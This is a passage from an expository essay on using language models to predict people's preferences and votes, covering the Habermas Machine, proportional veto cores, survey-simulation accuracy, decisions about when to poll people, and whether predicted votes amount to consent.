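Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, did put new statements to the people whose votes a model had predicted. Their system, the Habermas Machine, takes its name from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It looks for one statement that a whole group can endorse, whereas a slate may contain statements that contradict each other. A round of discussion takes about 15 minutes:

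1. About five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. One language model writes candidate group statements based on these opinions.
3. A second model, the personalized reward model, predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system does this several times to produce several winners.
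5. The participants rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. The participants criticize the chosen statement, the system writes revised versions, and the participants vote again.

In the experiments, each simulated election had 16 candidates, and the participants ranked four winners. The voting rule, the Schulze method, elects any statement that beats each of the others by majority. If there is none, it compares chains of majorities by their weakest links. Adding exact copies of a statement does not change the result. Kahng and colleagues found that majority-consistent rules like this one are fragile when predicted votes contain errors, so the participants' own vote is an important safeguard.

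To compare the system with people, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator. They offered mediators a bonus for writing the statement that their group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The machine's statements were longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length. In other groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original in 64 to 68 percent of cases.

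These results come from testing the whole system, so good writing could account for some of its success. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, an essay about the system, reports that the researchers removed parts of it one at a time and found that the predicted election contributed most to participants' endorsement. It also reports that the personalized reward model, built on the small and dated language model Chinchilla, worked better than a much larger model that had no training on such preferences.

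Participants rank only the four statements that reach them, so their rankings can reveal the model's errors about those statements but not about the candidates that lost the simulated elections. The model may have rejected a statement that everyone would have liked. Researchers could check for this by occasionally adding a randomly chosen rejected candidate to the participants' ballot.

### What a minority can block

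Tessler and colleagues also used text embeddings to measure how far the statements reflected minority views. On average, minorities made up 29 percent of a group, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 after the critiques. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, object that these figures are averages and that, in any particular group, the Schulze method lets a slim majority override everyone else.

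They propose choosing from the proportional veto core instead. A coalition with a share t of the people can block a statement if its members all prefer the same other statements to it, and those make up more than a share 1 − t of all possible statements. The core contains every statement that no coalition can block. With five people and 16 statements, one person has a share of 0.2 and can block their bottom three statements, since each has at least 13 others above it. Two people can block a statement if they both prefer the same ten others to it.

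The veto core depends on how often the language model writes each kind of statement. Suppose the model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult. The Schulze method treats the neutral statements as copies of one option and elects the insult. The veto core excludes the insult, because even a small minority can veto a statement if it prefers the other 99. But a model that usually wrote insults would weaken that protection, so somebody has to choose the model's starting distribution fairly.

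Nobody can check all possible statements, so Chooi and colleagues allow an error of ε: a coalition needs to prefer more than a 1 − t + ε share of the statements. They prove that the number of statements to generate and the number of questions asking people which statement they like least both grow roughly as 1/ε², and that no method can do much better in the worst case. They tested the method only on preferences that ChatGPT simulated.

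### How well language models predict individual answers

The participants in these projects wrote about the topic before a model predicted their votes. Survey researchers have tried to predict answers from less information. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) describes one version of the task, in which a language model predicts a respondent's missing answer from their answers to all the other questions.

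Language models often predict people's survey answers no better than simpler methods do. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared four language models with a demographic lookup, which predicts a person's answer from those of people with similar characteristics. On the General Social Survey of US adults, the lookup was right 58.9 percent of the time. The best language model tied with it, and the worst scored 49.6 percent. On the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, all four models did 13.9 to 21.8 points worse than the lookup when they gave a single answer. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) tested newer models (Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT 5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small) on filling gaps in survey data, and they did not always beat a method that relies only on how similar the questions are in meaning.

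*Probable but Not Valid* (2026) describes a project that built simulated versions of 1,052 Americans. Simulations based on interviews predicted these people's survey answers nearly as consistently as the people repeated their own, while simulations based only on demographics did worse. The paper also describes a language model, fine-tuned on the General Social Survey, that filled in missing answers well but was less accurate on questions no respondent had answered, the case that matters most for unseen options.

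People's consistency on retest is a useful benchmark for a predictor, but a predictor can exceed it. Suppose someone would answer yes nine times out of ten. Two of their answers will match 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a predictor that always says yes will be right 90 percent of the time. The interval between the two surveys also matters. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses one survey with a ten-day gap and another with a two-year gap, and points out that real changes of opinion make people look less reliable than they are.

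Accuracy also varies with the groups a developer wants to compare. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) tested predictions for 22 new questions, using a study plan registered in advance. The table shows how well two methods reproduced the order of the questions, where 1 is a perfect match. The first method used half of the human respondents to predict the other half. The second used a language model with no extra training.

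| What determines the order of the questions | Other half of respondents | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Difference by race | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Difference by employment | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.35 | 0.08 |

The model did worst on ideology, but conservatives and liberals differed so little on these questions that even the human ranking was mostly noise. For employment, the model was almost as good as real respondents. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* warns that predictions may also be less accurate for people who struggle to put their views into words or who don't write in standard English.

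### Whether the errors cancel out

As with virtual voting, prediction errors cancel out over many respondents only if they are independent. The first row of the table suggests they are not, because the order of the average answers was nearly identical in the two halves of the human sample but clearly different for the model.

*Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) shows how a shared error can arise. In the study, 31 language models answered a question about disliking change on behalf of 30 real people. The models produced a plausible average but made people too similar. The standard deviation of the people's own answers was 0.83, while that of the simulated people's average answers was typically 0.55. Most models also relied too heavily on one detail in the descriptions, predicting that anyone who said the changes were not relevant to them disliked change. An aggregate of these predictions might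 get the average right and still miss a minority with strong views.

A majority can change sides even when the predictor is fairly accurate. Suppose 53 percent of people prefer a new option. If the model is right about 75 percent of its supporters and 75 percent of its opponents, the predicted support is

0.53 × 0.75 + 0.47 × 0.25 = 0.515

so the majority survives. If the model is right about 70 percent of supporters and 80 percent of opponents, its overall accuracy is still 75 percent, but the predicted support is

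0.53 × 0.70 + 0.47 × 0.20 = 0.465

and the option loses. Developers therefore need to check accuracy separately for each side of a question, and for each group of people.

### When to ask again

Asking people about every new option would defeat the purpose of predicting their views. There are four main reasons to ask about a particular one:

- It lies outside the region that existing answers settle.
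- The predicted vote is close.
- Models with different training data or different base models disagree.
- A mistake would be costly.

Sometimes the developer needs to ask only one person. In the ibuprofen example, Chloe's vote between A and the near-empty reply G is the only one still unknown, and it decides the result. With the weights assumed earlier, she would choose G. Asking Ana to choose between A and F would not change the result, because the other two already form a majority for F.

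With a large population, a developer can weigh the cost of a poll against the mistakes it would prevent:

saving = (chance of a wrong choice without a poll − chance with a poll) × cost of a wrong choice

A poll is worth running if the saving is larger than its cost. The chance of a wrong choice without a poll is Φ(−m/s), where Φ is again the cumulative normal curve, m is the distance of the predicted share from 50 percent, and s is the typical error in predicted shares. A developer can estimate s by comparing predictions with real votes on earlier new options.

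Suppose the developer of a chatbot about medicines can poll 400 people for $1 each, with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. The table applies the rule to six possible changes, assuming that errors are normally distributed and that the developer combines the poll with the prediction.

| Proposed change | Predicted support | Typical error (points) | Cost of a wrong choice | Wrong without poll | Wrong with poll | Saving |
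|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendlier greeting | 52% | 5 | $500 | 34% | 14% | $105 |
| Shorter list of side effects | 52% | 5 | $5,000 | 34% | 14% | $1,050 |
| Brand names added | 58% | 5 | $5,000 | 5% | 4% | $90 |
| More referrals to pharmacists | 58% | 5 | $50,000 | 5% | 4% | $880 |
| Diagrams, on which models disagree | 58% | 12 | $5,000 | 25% | 5% | $1,000 |
| Spoken replies, unlike anything compared before | 50% | 12 | $5,000 | 50% | 7% | $2,170 |

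The developer should poll people about every change except the greeting and the brand names. That costs $1,600, compared with $2,400 for polling all six changes. For spoken replies, the developer ignores the model's prediction and starts from an even chance, because the earlier answers contain no relevant evidence. The costs of a wrong choice are the weakest part of the calculation, since someone has to estimate the harm in dollars.

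Predictions can also make each poll smaller. The developer compares the polled people's real votes with the predictions for them and uses the difference to correct the predicted result for everyone. If opinion is evenly split and the model is right about a fraction a of the people on each side, the poll needs 1 − (2a − 1)² times as many respondents as one without predictions to reach the same precision. It needs only a quarter fewer respondents at 75 percent accuracy, but 64 percent fewer at 90 percent accuracy.

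Models can confidently make the same mistake, so the developer should also poll people about a few randomly chosen options on which the models agree. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* suggests two checks that take less work: showing participants their predicted preferences so they can correct them, and asking a clarifying question when the model is unsure about someone's preferences.

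### Updating the voters

People's values change, so an accurate prediction may become outdated. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) proposes a system that updates a simulated jury without retraining the whole model. The system first learns a small set of basic reward functions from many people's comparisons and represents each person by a list of weights on those functions. When a decision comes up, a language model writes several candidate replies, a jury of these personal models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Later, new participants answer some of the original questions. The system keeps the basic reward functions fixed and fits only the newcomers' weights, which may take as few as ten comparisons each.

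If the jury keeps everyone recruited in the last ω periods, Freedman proves that

distance between jury and current population ≤ average fitting error + sampling error + (ω − 1)δ/2

where δ is the most that the population's values can shift in one period. With yearly recruitment and δ at 0.02, keeping five years of jurors adds at most 0.04 to the distance, and keeping ten adds at most 0.09. A longer window reduces the sampling error because the jury is larger, so the best length depends on how fast values change.

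The bound doesn't cover values that the fixed basic rewards cannot express. If people start to care about something that nobody considered when the system learned those rewards, no choice of weights will capture it. A small distance also doesn't guarantee that the jury would pick the same winner as the population.

Freedman's experiment could not reveal the problem of missing values, because it simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries and generated their preferences from the same six moral dimensions that it used as basic rewards. The models fitted to these people correctly ordered 86 to 91 percent of pairs of new replies. Four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases when the jury came from a single century, but in only one of three when it mixed the centuries. The choice of voting rule may therefore matter more when the jury is more diverse.

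This system polls people again, but on the old questions. It still predicts the votes on new replies, so a developer would also need to poll people about some of those replies.

### Whether a predicted vote counts as consent

Some proposals would give predicted votes a formal role in politics. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* explores training a "digital twin" for each voter, using data from an experiment during Brazil's 2022 election in which people put together a government programme. One objection is that even a correct prediction of someone's consent doesn't replace getting it, just as a doctor who correctly predicts that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask.

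*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* makes a related argument about RLHF. The people who give feedback do not know what a system will learn from it or how their answers will affect new cases. The paper presents this as a reason to doubt that the procedure would be democratically legitimate, even if everyone affected took part. Freedman also warns that a system that looks democratic could still produce unrepresentative results, because somebody chooses the jury, the questions and the voting rule.

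One reply is that people often consent to a procedure without consenting to each result. Voters elect representatives who decide on bills that did not exist when they were elected, and shareholders let others cast their votes. On this view, a person can authorize a model to vote on their behalf, as long as they know which matters it will decide and can inspect its votes, overrule it and withdraw. The food charity's system met some of these conditions, because its participants examined their models and chose which one would represent them. The final vote that Fish and colleagues propose would meet more of them.

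The reply applies only to people who have given that permission. It does not cover someone whose old survey answers a developer has used to model them as a voter, or the people in Pittsburgh who ate the donated food and had no vote. Voters can also remove a representative who decides badly, and a representative can explain a decision, whereas a model's stated reasons may not be the real cause of its prediction.

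Accurate predictions do not fully answer the objection either, because taking part can change what people want. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants said after 30 percent of rounds that their view had moved closer to the group's. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, but it did not rise in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. A model that perfectly predicted everyone's initial vote would have missed these changes. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues on similar grounds that AI should support the human side of democratic participation. Standing permission to predict people's votes may be enough for choosing a chatbot's greeting, but the developer has to ask people about a decision they would expect to discuss first.
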